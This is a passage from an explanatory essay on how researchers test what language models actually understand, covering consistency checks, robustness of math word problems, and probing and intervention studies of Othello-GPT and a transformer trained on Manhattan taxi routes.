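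Another experiment in the same paper helps to distinguish a stable misunderstanding from an unstable one. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example of that concept. The answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, less than 2 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and 2 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Yet 39 per cent of the examples R1 produced in the main test were wrong. The two tests used different instructions, but the results suggest that R1 was often consistently mistaken. Such errors are easier to map because they should recur on similar examples.

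Mancoridis and colleagues then automated the comparison. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time. The researchers call this result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. But the method counts every grading slip as a misunderstanding, so the result may not be a true lower bound.

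### From word problems to current models

In 2024 Mirzadeh and other researchers introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They reported that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem reduced a model's accuracy by up to 65 per cent. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that they concluded language models match patterns instead of genuinely reasoning.

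Later work has narrowed that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined how changing the names and numbers in problems affects older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. For five of them, the effect disappeared under every prompt tested. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, increasing the strength of each change in steps. Distracting context made only GPT-4o mini's performance collapse, and the stronger models handled most of the other changes.

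The leading models also do well on harder mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters the text of problems from the American competition AIME in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Open-weight models lost far more, and some fell to zero on particular alterations. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to the best models of 2026, at least in mathematics. GPT-5.4 was not as steady on everyday advice, where its selectivity was 0.61.

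### Slip, bounded weakness or general deficit

Asking a model one version of a question many times can make it seem much more or less competent than it is. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a family puzzle: if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is one of them. Changing these to other small numbers doesn't make the puzzle harder, yet GPT-4 was almost never right on one version and almost always right on another, with 60 attempts at each.

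To find out what was going wrong, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family and changed the question. Models could reliably work out how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are altogether, so the failures did not come from reading the problem, adding or handling simple family relations. But the large swings in accuracy returned when the team rewrote the original puzzle, for instance to be about friends instead of siblings. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better but still fluctuated. The team calls this a general deficit. Their evidence is strong for puzzles with this structure, but showing a deficit in reasoning as a whole would require testing many other kinds of puzzles.

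A failure is a slip if the model rarely repeats it on the same question or close variants. It is a bounded weakness if it recurs on questions that share some feature and disappears when that feature is absent. It is a general deficit if it recurs across questions that have little in common except the competence they require.

By this standard, the car wash failure differs between models. GPT-5.4 has a bounded weakness, since it made the cautious choice in only 47 per cent of its answers to the paired scenarios when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 100 per cent for every other kind of constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed the same kind of constraint 4 per cent of the time, and there was no scenario where it usually did so, so its errors look like slips. Needless caution is the broadest of the three failures, because the ten models together showed it for every kind of constraint,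 in 19 to 28 per cent of answers.

These boundaries are still rough. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios required an object to be at the destination, and a narrower feature, such as whether the scenario involves a vehicle, might explain GPT-5.4's errors better.

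## Checking whether internal structure guides behaviour

The best-known test of a model's internal structure concerns Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a crow outside a window that hears two players call out their moves but can't see the board. After many games the crow starts calling out moves itself, and nearly all of them are legal, so it must be keeping track of the board. Researchers have looked inside Othello-GPT to check whether it does the same, and their work shows that much remains to be checked after a probe succeeds.

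### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Each of these tests asks more of the internal evidence than the one before it:

1. A probe can read the information out of the model's activations.
2. The same kind of probe does much worse on an untrained network or with arbitrary labels.
3. Changing the information inside the model changes its behaviour in the way researchers predicted.
4. The structure accounts for most of what the model does in the domain.
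5. The model still uses the structure on inputs unlike its training data.

Controls matter because a probe can be accurate without revealing anything about the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed what they called control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe learns to tell nouns from verbs using a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang would also give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and train the same kind of probe to predict those. The model can't have learned labels that somebody has just made up. If the probe predicts them well anyway, it has memorised which activations go with which word, and it may have done the same with the nouns and verbs. The informative figure is therefore the difference,

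accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

A large nonlinear probe can score very well on the real labels and almost as well on random labels. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise, so the gap between their two scores tends to be larger.

Another control is to probe an untrained network, whose weights are still random. The network passes on some information about its input, so a probe can do fairly well even though the network has learned nothing.

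### Reading the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, and a list of moves doesn't show who holds each square. Even so, the move that Othello-GPT rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy.

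The team then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they got on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with at least 25.4 per cent on an untrained network.

That difference is large, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board. The untrained network is some evidence against this, because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe couldn't recover the board from them. The trained model might still have computed only part of the board, with the probe computing the rest.

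Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry by relabelling each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so what a linear probe for black had to detect changed from turn to turn. With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 61.8 per cent for always guessing each square's most likely state. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so it could not have replayed the game's captures itself.

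Random labels are less of a concern here than with words, because Nanda and colleagues scored the probes on 1,000 held-back games. Positions from the middle of a game seldom recur, so memorising old ones would be little help. Their result is also a warning about negative findings, since Li and colleagues had reasonably concluded that the board had no simple linear form after probing for the wrong variable.

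### Changing the board

To test whether the model uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc there. This edit changes which moves should be legal. They took the model's *N* highest-ranked moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out as errors. Measured against the edited board, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit to its activations and 0.12 with it.

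After editing one layer, the team had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because a layer left unedited could restore the original disc. This makes sense if several layers contribute to the model's representation of the board, each with access to information about the moves.

Half of the test cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The model can't have memorised suitable moves for those boards, yet the edits worked even better on them, with an average of 0.06 errors.

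The simpler labels also allowed a simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector to the activations,

*x′* = *x* + *αv*,

where *v* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and *α* sets the strength. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02. The same directions that read the board can therefore also rewrite it, which is strong evidence that the probes found something the model uses.

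Philosophers have proposed a similar requirement. Nicholas Shea argued in 2014 that a structure represents something when relations among its parts match relations among the things it stands for, and the system exploits that match to do its job. The second condition is needed because such matches are common. The rings in a tree trunk match the years of its life, but the tree doesn't use them to work out its age. Iwan Williams (2026) applies this to language models and argues that a structural match with the world is not enough for a model to represent the world, but that a match could be enough if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success. Williams also raises the concern that a model that handles only text may not be performing tasks about the world at all. This is less of a problem for Othello-GPT, because the board alone determines whether its moves are legal.

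Probes can provide evidence that a model's internal structure matches the board, but interventions are needed to test whether the model uses that structure. Othello-GPT has both kinds of evidence for the contents of each square, but there is less evidence for the arrangement of the squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the separate probe directions can be rebuilt from shared parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each colour, and a matrix that binds them together. The geometry of these parts resembles the layout of the board, which makes it less likely that the model stores 64 unrelated facts. But the interventions changed only the contents of squares, not their positions, so they don't show that the model uses the layout.

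### How much of the play the board explains

*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers have been converging on the weak sense of "world model". Othello-GPT satisfies this sense because probes can recover the board from it, but the model could still choose many of its moves without using that information.

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the model's internal board guides its moves. If the model works out the board and then derives the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the first half of the game, it generally did. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a shortcut may be good enough. Editing the internal board in these late positions still changed the moves as predicted, with an average of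 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has several circuits that do the same job.

The part of the model that does use the board looks rather untidy. In 2024 other researchers found a neuron that follows a narrow rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would learn one rule for captures and apply it to every line on the board, but this neuron covers only part of one row. Its rule also doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong and other neurons have to correct it.

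Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board, with at most four questions in a row. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, these trees explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

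They also checked whether these neurons do what their trees suggest. A move can be legal because of discs along a diagonal, for example, or along a row. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell to under a hundredth of its original value. Excluding squares near the centre, this happened in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal and 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did.

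The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons work as their trees describe. But in the other 92 per cent of cases the move kept more than a hundredth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms. Local rules therefore account for a substantial part of Othello-GPT's play, but nobody has yet shown that they account for all of it.

### Unfamiliar games

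Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on games with that opening, it still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. Memorised games therefore can't explain this result, though some of the positions could have come up in training through a different order of moves.

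A version with the same design, trained on about 112,000 human tournament games, did much worse. Its top choice of move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and even nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4 per cent of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes further tests by the researchers behind the Manhattan taxi study. Two different openings can lead to the same board, where the same moves are legal, but the tournament version accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after the other. The version trained on random games treated equivalent boards alike. When the researchers replaced even a small share of the tournament version's moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced became invalid.

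Random play reaches far more kinds of position than expert play, which probably explains some of this. The random-play version was also trained on nearly 180 times as many games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A finding about one Othello-GPT doesn't necessarily hold for the other, even though they share a name and a design.

Even the better version gets less reliable as a game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. This measure is stricter than the 0.01 per cent error rate, which considers only the model's top choice. Sampling from the model's probabilities would produce illegal moves fairly often near the end of a game, even though its top choice is almost always legal.

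Cao and colleagues could also detect illegal moves from the model's internal activations. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and moving out of turn. So far this is the weakest kind of evidence, because the team has left it to future work to test whether changing these signals would change the model's moves.

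### Do enough local rules amount to competence?

An Othello move is legal when an unbroken line of the opponent's discs runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own. Counting every direction and length of line, there are 960 such patterns for the 60 squares where a disc can be played. A model that tracked the board and had a correct rule for each pattern would recognise every legal move in every position. If competence is the capacity to meet the standard of a task, such a model seems competent, since it's hard to see what more the task requires.

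Local rules may also suit the way a language model computes. A person updates the board after each move. As Nanda and colleagues note, a model that did the same would need about as many layers as there are moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel, and many small checks that correct each other are a reasonable way to do that. An ordinary Othello program also checks one square after another while it runs. Its general rule is in the source code, and someone who saw only the individual checks might miss it.

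Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) give the best argument for "no" in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. In a language with exactly four sentences (*aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*), a system that stores all four as a list will behave perfectly, but nothing about a list explains why it has four entries and not three. A system with the parts *a*, *b* and *R* and a rule for combining them gets all four sentences together.

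Goodale and Mascarenhas defend an old argument about the human mind, that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They are responding to researchers who believe that neural networks now meet this standard. They tested a network trained specifically to combine made-up words systematically. It struggled with rules only slightly different from those it was trained on, and it behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. Their argument also applies to Othello. If one of the 960 rules were missing, the other 959 wouldn't supply it, and the gap might not show up in ordinary games for a long time.

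In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) takes a position in between. Freeborn holds that a system understands some property of its subject when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the subject in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it describes the data more briefly than a full list would and predicts better than chance. By this standard, memorised games would not count as understanding, but 960 patterns that cover every possible position would count for a great deal, because they compress the data enormously. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often reach this kind of understanding, but that it is usually "fractured", meaning it consists of locally reliable fragments rather than a few principles that the system reuses everywhere.

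The two answers conflict less if we separate reliability from generality. Enough local rules can make a model reliable over the range they cover, but they are evidence against the claim that it uses one general method. They also make reliability harder to guarantee. If a system applies one general rule, finding that rule and checking that nothing overrides it covers all cases at once, whereas local rules must each be checked separately. That is feasible for 960 patterns on a board, but not for everything a large language model might be asked.

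Language models also seem to do arithmetic by combining partial methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Yaniv Nikankin and other researchers found that models often use a collection of heuristics, some of which apply only within a certain range of numbers. Anthropic's researchers found something similar when they traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the answer is around 92, and another determines that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Neither path can add by itself, but together they give 95. Still, a neural network can learn a general method, as the small model that adds by rotating a circle shows.

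### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues think untidiness of this kind could be a widespread problem. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis predicts two faults in networks trained in the usual way, by adjusting the weights step by step towards a fixed goal. A representation is fractured if the network handles a single idea, such as addition, with separate pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind them.

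They demonstrate both faults in very small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Each neuron's output can be drawn as an image in the same way, which makes the entire computation visible.

One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site made mutated offspring from them. Users didn't need a goal, but one line of descent produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a randomly initialised network with the same architecture to copy the skull, using the usual training method, and the two pictures look identical.

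In the bred network, the left and right halves match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its last layer, and most of its neurons contain irregular patches that don't resemble a skull. Changing one weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, every weight change tested only distorted the picture.

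Kumar and colleagues found disorder in the trained network along other directions in its activations as well as in single neurons. This is evidence against the objection that the network is just as orderly if we look along the right directions. They also found the disorder with two other pictures and with a more common type of neuron. They think the order of learning matters, because symmetry appeared in the bred network's ancestors long before anything like a skull, and everything later was built on it.

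The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart, and they draw this skull equally reliably. They differ in what happens when somebody alters them, for instance to draw a different face. The experiment therefore bears on only one aspect of competence, which is how easily a network can learn something new. It can't show that the trained network fails on unfamiliar inputs, because there are none. Training on only one picture is also unlikely to teach a network that skulls in general are symmetrical, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the fragmented representation.

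### The evidence from large models

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely on other people's work, including the studies of Othello and arithmetic, and on a few experiments of their own. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the total wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. It could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Kumar and colleagues tried each version about three times.

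Running more trials is easy, but justifying the inference from behaviour to structure is harder. Separate mechanisms for pencils and chickens would produce this pattern, but so would one mechanism that other parts of the model sometimes disturb. For example, when GPT-4o replaced the words, it also changed "am" to "are", which kept the sentence grammatical. Kumar and colleagues read this as a hint of entanglement, but it doesn't show that the model has two separate ways of finding every other item. GPT-4 adds up the animals correctly, which they suggest could mean either that the mechanisms have merged or that better coverage hides a remaining fracture. If success and failure are both compatible with fracture, we can only test for it by looking inside the model.

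Few studies have checked whether a model's internal structure guides its behaviour. Howe and Wingate (2026) come close in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. Training data often present one idea in several forms, such as a fact in English and Swahili or a function in Python and Haskell, and Howe and Wingate report that language models can keep these forms in separate compartments. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues mathematically that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, but leaves the experiments for later.

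Researchers who can't inspect a model's internals can at least use carefully designed questions to detect a rule of thumb. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the computer code for diagrams of pulley systems and asked how much each system would multiply a person's pull. There were five possible answers. GPT-4o did best, with 26.1 per cent right, and the models' estimates mostly rose with the number of pulleys. Counting pulleys is a sensible shortcut because systems with more pulleys usually multiply the pull more.

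Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a broken one that had the same number of pulleys. When the broken system's parts were scattered at random, the models usually picked out the working one, scoring 0.8, where 1 is perfect. When the broken system was properly connected but passed no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about chance level. The models apparently registered roughly where the parts were without following how force travelled through them. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

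The fracture hypothesis is plausible for large models, and the work on arithmetic gives it some support. But no one has shown how common fracture is in these models, or that it causes their everyday mistakes.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to give it a new task and see what it relies on. Keyon Vafa, who also led the taxi study, and three other researchers did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in a huge number of simulated solar systems. It became extremely good at predicting where a planet would go next.

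Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *G* is a constant. If the model had organised its predictions around this law, it should need only a little further training to state the force on a planet. The researchers gave it that training and then had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and when they repeated the exercise with other samples of solar systems, they got a different formula each time.

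This seriously weakens the case that accurate orbits show a model has discovered gravity, though the model can still predict orbits. Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a model that only has to continue a path doesn't need to represent forces. The method is also open to some doubt, because a short round of extra training might fail to bring out a useful quantity that the model contains. The changing formulas are harder to explain this way, since a model that relied on one law should have produced roughly the same formula each time.

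The team ran a similar test on models trained on Othello, giving them a little extra training to output the board. The models often got squares wrong, but in many cases the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This is what we would expect if the models had learned mainly to distinguish positions by their legal moves. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect boards that linear probes recovered, unless the difference comes from the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on as many as 3.5 million games, enough to find the board wherever it is represented in the model, whereas a model given only a few examples of a new task has to rely on the distinctions that are easiest to use.

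## Tracing a failure to its cause inside a model trained on taxi routes

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained language models on driving directions for Manhattan and concluded from the models' mistakes that none of them had learned the street map. In September 2026 another team looked inside one of those models and found an accurate map. They also found a reason why the model still made illegal turns, and partly repaired the problem.

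### Directions without a map

The models were trained on lines of text, without a map. Each line named a starting intersection and a destination, listed moves such as N, SW and E, and ended with a token marking the end of the ride. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

Vafa and colleagues made three training sets and trained a separate model on each:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from 2014. This gave 2.9 million routes.
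- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest routes after imaginary traffic had slowed some streets, with 50 different patterns of traffic. This gave 31 million routes.
- Random walks: routes that start at a random intersection and take every turn at random. This gave 91 million routes.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. Each model's top-rated move was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. For new pairs of intersections, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest. A linear probe on the last layer also identified the taxi's current intersection with an accuracy of at least 0.91, compared with 0.10 for an untrained network.

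### Testing whether routes lead to the same place

The Connect-4 example showed that a model can choose legal next moves while keeping track of almost nothing, so Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that check more than the next move.

The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. The researchers had the model generate 30 continuations of the first route, then checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1 per cent after the second route. The pair failed if any move fell below that threshold.

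The distinction test works as it did for the Connect-4 boards, but compares two routes that lead to different situations. Recall is again the share of real differences in legal continuations that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real.

The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination.

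| Result | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of position probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

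The two models trained on shortest paths could barely handle detours. The random-walk model handled them well until they were very frequent. When the researchers always substituted the legal move it rated least likely, its success rate at the 75 per cent detour level fell to 0.51.

The random-walk model also passed the distinction test almost perfectly, so the evidence against it was mainly its compression score. That score depends a good deal on the minimum probability a move needs to count as accepted. With a threshold of one in a million, compression rises to 0.99, but distinction recall drops to 0.11 because the model also accepts many illegal continuations.

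### A map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that drew a map implied by 6,400 of each model's routes. The program started with the real intersections and drew a real street whenever a move matched one. Otherwise, it added a new street of limited length, choosing the one that let it follow the rest of the route for longest. The map for the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that faced east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above their neighbours.

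A model with a sound map might still produce such a drawing if it made occasional slips. To test this, the researchers took a set of correct routes and changed the direction of a move at random in the same share of routes as the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's map itself was incoherent.

This control is good evidence that random slips don't explain the bad drawing, but it is weaker evidence against slips that follow a pattern. A corrupted route has one wrong label, and the rest still follows real streets. But once a model's estimate of its position is wrong, it may keep making moves that would suit somewhere else, which could make the drawing much worse even if the model's map is sound.

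### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the same random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). Two of them had already argued for giving internal structure more weight, so they had a position to defend, but the team used interventions as well as probes.

For each intersection *v*, they averaged the model's activations over many visits to get *c<sub>v</sub>*, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

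*u<sub>v</sub>* = *c<sub>v</sub>* − *c̄*.

Averaging the model's activations over the times the taxi is at an intersection gives a direction that represents that intersection. The taxi's position can then be estimated by finding the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

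They then tested whether the model uses these directions, by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose that the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its goal. Intersection T is also one move from the goal, but the move from T is a different one. The researchers changed the activations *h* once, at layer 11, to

*h′* = *h* + 1.5 *u*<sub>T</sub> − 1.5 *u*<sub>X</sub>,

and checked whether the model now chose the move that leads from T to the goal. In a set of 200 trials it did so 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and edits that used random intersections worked 8 per cent of the time. In a larger run that covered nearly every intersection, 94 per cent of them passed in more than half of their trials.

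A map also has to record which intersections the streets connect. The researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a legal move and checked which intersection's direction grew most in response. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. They also trained linear probes on three quarters of the intersections to predict where each move would lead. On the remaining quarter, the probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time.

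The model has a mechanism for heading towards its destination that is separate from its knowledge of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues call it a goal compass, a circular pattern in the activations whose angle gives the direction of the goal with a median error of about 18 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but on trips of 18 to 32 moves the taxi reached its goal only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent.

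### Why the model makes illegal moves

When Beckmann and colleagues ran the model on trips like those behind the drawn map, it made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of them. The goal on these trips is typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data. The model does worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up only 0.1 per cent of those in rides like the training data, but 5.4 per cent of those on the long trips, where they account for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves.

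The model stores its intersections in superposition. Its activations have 1,600 dimensions, but the directions for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 of them, so many of the directions overlap. Suppose that the signal for the true intersection has strength *w*, and that the direction for some wrong intersection is at an angle *θ* to the true one. The reading for the wrong intersection is then

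*w* cos *θ* + *e*,

where *e* is whatever other activity happens to point that way. The wrong intersection overtakes the right one when

*e* > *w* (1 − cos *θ*).

With a signal of 500 and a cosine of 0.65, the stray activity has to exceed 175 to cause a mistake. If the signal weakens to 244, a typical value in one group of the failures, stray activity of about 85 is enough. The stray activity also grows on long rides, which makes a mistake still more likely.

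Most of these mistakes are harmless because the intersections whose directions lie closest together tend to have the same legal moves, so the model picks a legal move despite having the wrong position. It also works out its position partly from its record of earlier positions, and it recovers within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

The illegal moves mostly occur when the signal is weaker than in these harmless cases. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, a less similar intersection has a higher reading than the true one, and the model makes a move that is legal there. In another quarter, the true intersection still has the highest reading, but wrong ones add enough support for an illegal move. In 29 per cent, the signal is so weak that the strongest rival barely resembles the true intersection. Another 16 per cent occur late in a ride, when a signal to give up and stop has appeared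 and the activations have grown unusually large.

To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the signal and added noise in rides where the model represented its position correctly, which produced illegal moves. Removing the stray activity from rides that were about to fail cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

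Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between overlapping features, which is a little too simple. They acknowledge that overlap doesn't fully explain the 29 per cent of failures with a very weak position signal. A weak signal combined with noise explains more of the failures. The cause of the weakening is only partly known. Changing only the destination, from a nearby one to a distant one, weakened the signal in about 87 per cent of cases. The researchers think the model learned this adjustment, but they don't know what purpose it serves.

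### Strengthening the position signal

If losing track of position causes the failures, supplying the position should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of long trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on the harsher detour test, where the model must stop at its destination despite frequent unlikely detours, rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

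When the researchers told the model where the taxi was, this eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves but only about a quarter of the detour failures. Most of the detour failures therefore have some other cause or need a stronger repair. The experiment helps diagnose failures but would be of little practical use as a fix, since it relies on the researchers to supply the taxi's location.

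The work also shows that the compression score had measured how well the model handles long rides more than whether it recognises that two routes meet. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors began later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A high score can mislead too, because a model can make the same mistakes after both routes. Very early in training, a smaller model scored 0.40 this way, when only 1.8 per cent of its long trips stayed on real streets.

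Longer training helps even when the model isn't given its position. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower models on the same random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75 per cent of moves replaced at random, a model trained the ordinary way produced valid routes 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the original model. A second version, also trained to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move, reached 95 per cent.

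Beckmann and colleagues examined both of these models and found maps of broadly similar quality to the original's. But the models lost track of their position less often, on 0.56 and 0.24 per cent of moves, compared with 1.52 per cent for the original. Because size and training changed together, the comparison can't show which of them helped. The results suggest that a model can become more reliable without first acquiring a much better map.

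### The two models with poor maps

The reanalysis changed the conclusion for only one of the three models. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two, they could read position reliably for 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1 per cent in the noisy one. Their probes predicted the next intersection correctly 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of the time, respectively. Both models had a working goal compass but not much of a map. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about the inside of these two models as well as their behaviour, though they had relied on behaviour alone.

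The difference most likely comes from the training data. Shortest routes include few of the turns that random walks cover. However, the random-walk set was also by far the largest, and the shortest-path model was much smaller than the other two, so the variety of turns may not be the whole explanation.

Vafa and colleagues' probe had scored 0.91 on the shortest-path model, which seems inconsistent with a map that is reliable at one intersection in eight. Two differences in method explain much of the gap.

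One difference is how each team read the position from the model's activations. Vafa and colleagues trained a classifier, which can use any information in the activations that helps identify the intersection. Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations with each intersection's average, which works only if different visits to an intersection produce similar activations. When they tried both methods on the shortest-path model, the classifier was 92.3 per cent accurate and the comparison with averages was 53.9 per cent accurate.

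The scoring also differs. The 0.91 is the share of positions in the test routes that the probe got right. The 12.7 per cent is the share of intersections that the averages got right on at least 90 per cent of visits. An intersection that a method gets right on 80 per cent of visits therefore adds correct answers to the first kind of score but counts as a failure in the second.

The trained probe read the taxi's position more accurately than the averages did, but it was a worse guide to what the model uses. Edits along the probe's directions teleported the taxi in 20.5 per cent of trials, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages and 2.5 per cent with no edit. The probe may have been combining clues that the model never combines. Each ride begins with its origin and destination, and on a shortest path these and the moves so far nearly determine where the taxi is. With enough labelled examples,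 a classifier could learn a separate combination for every intersection. A control by Beckmann and colleagues fits this explanation. When they tested probes on intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes identified the current position 50.3 per cent of the time in the shortest-path model and more than 99 per cent of the time in the random-walk models.

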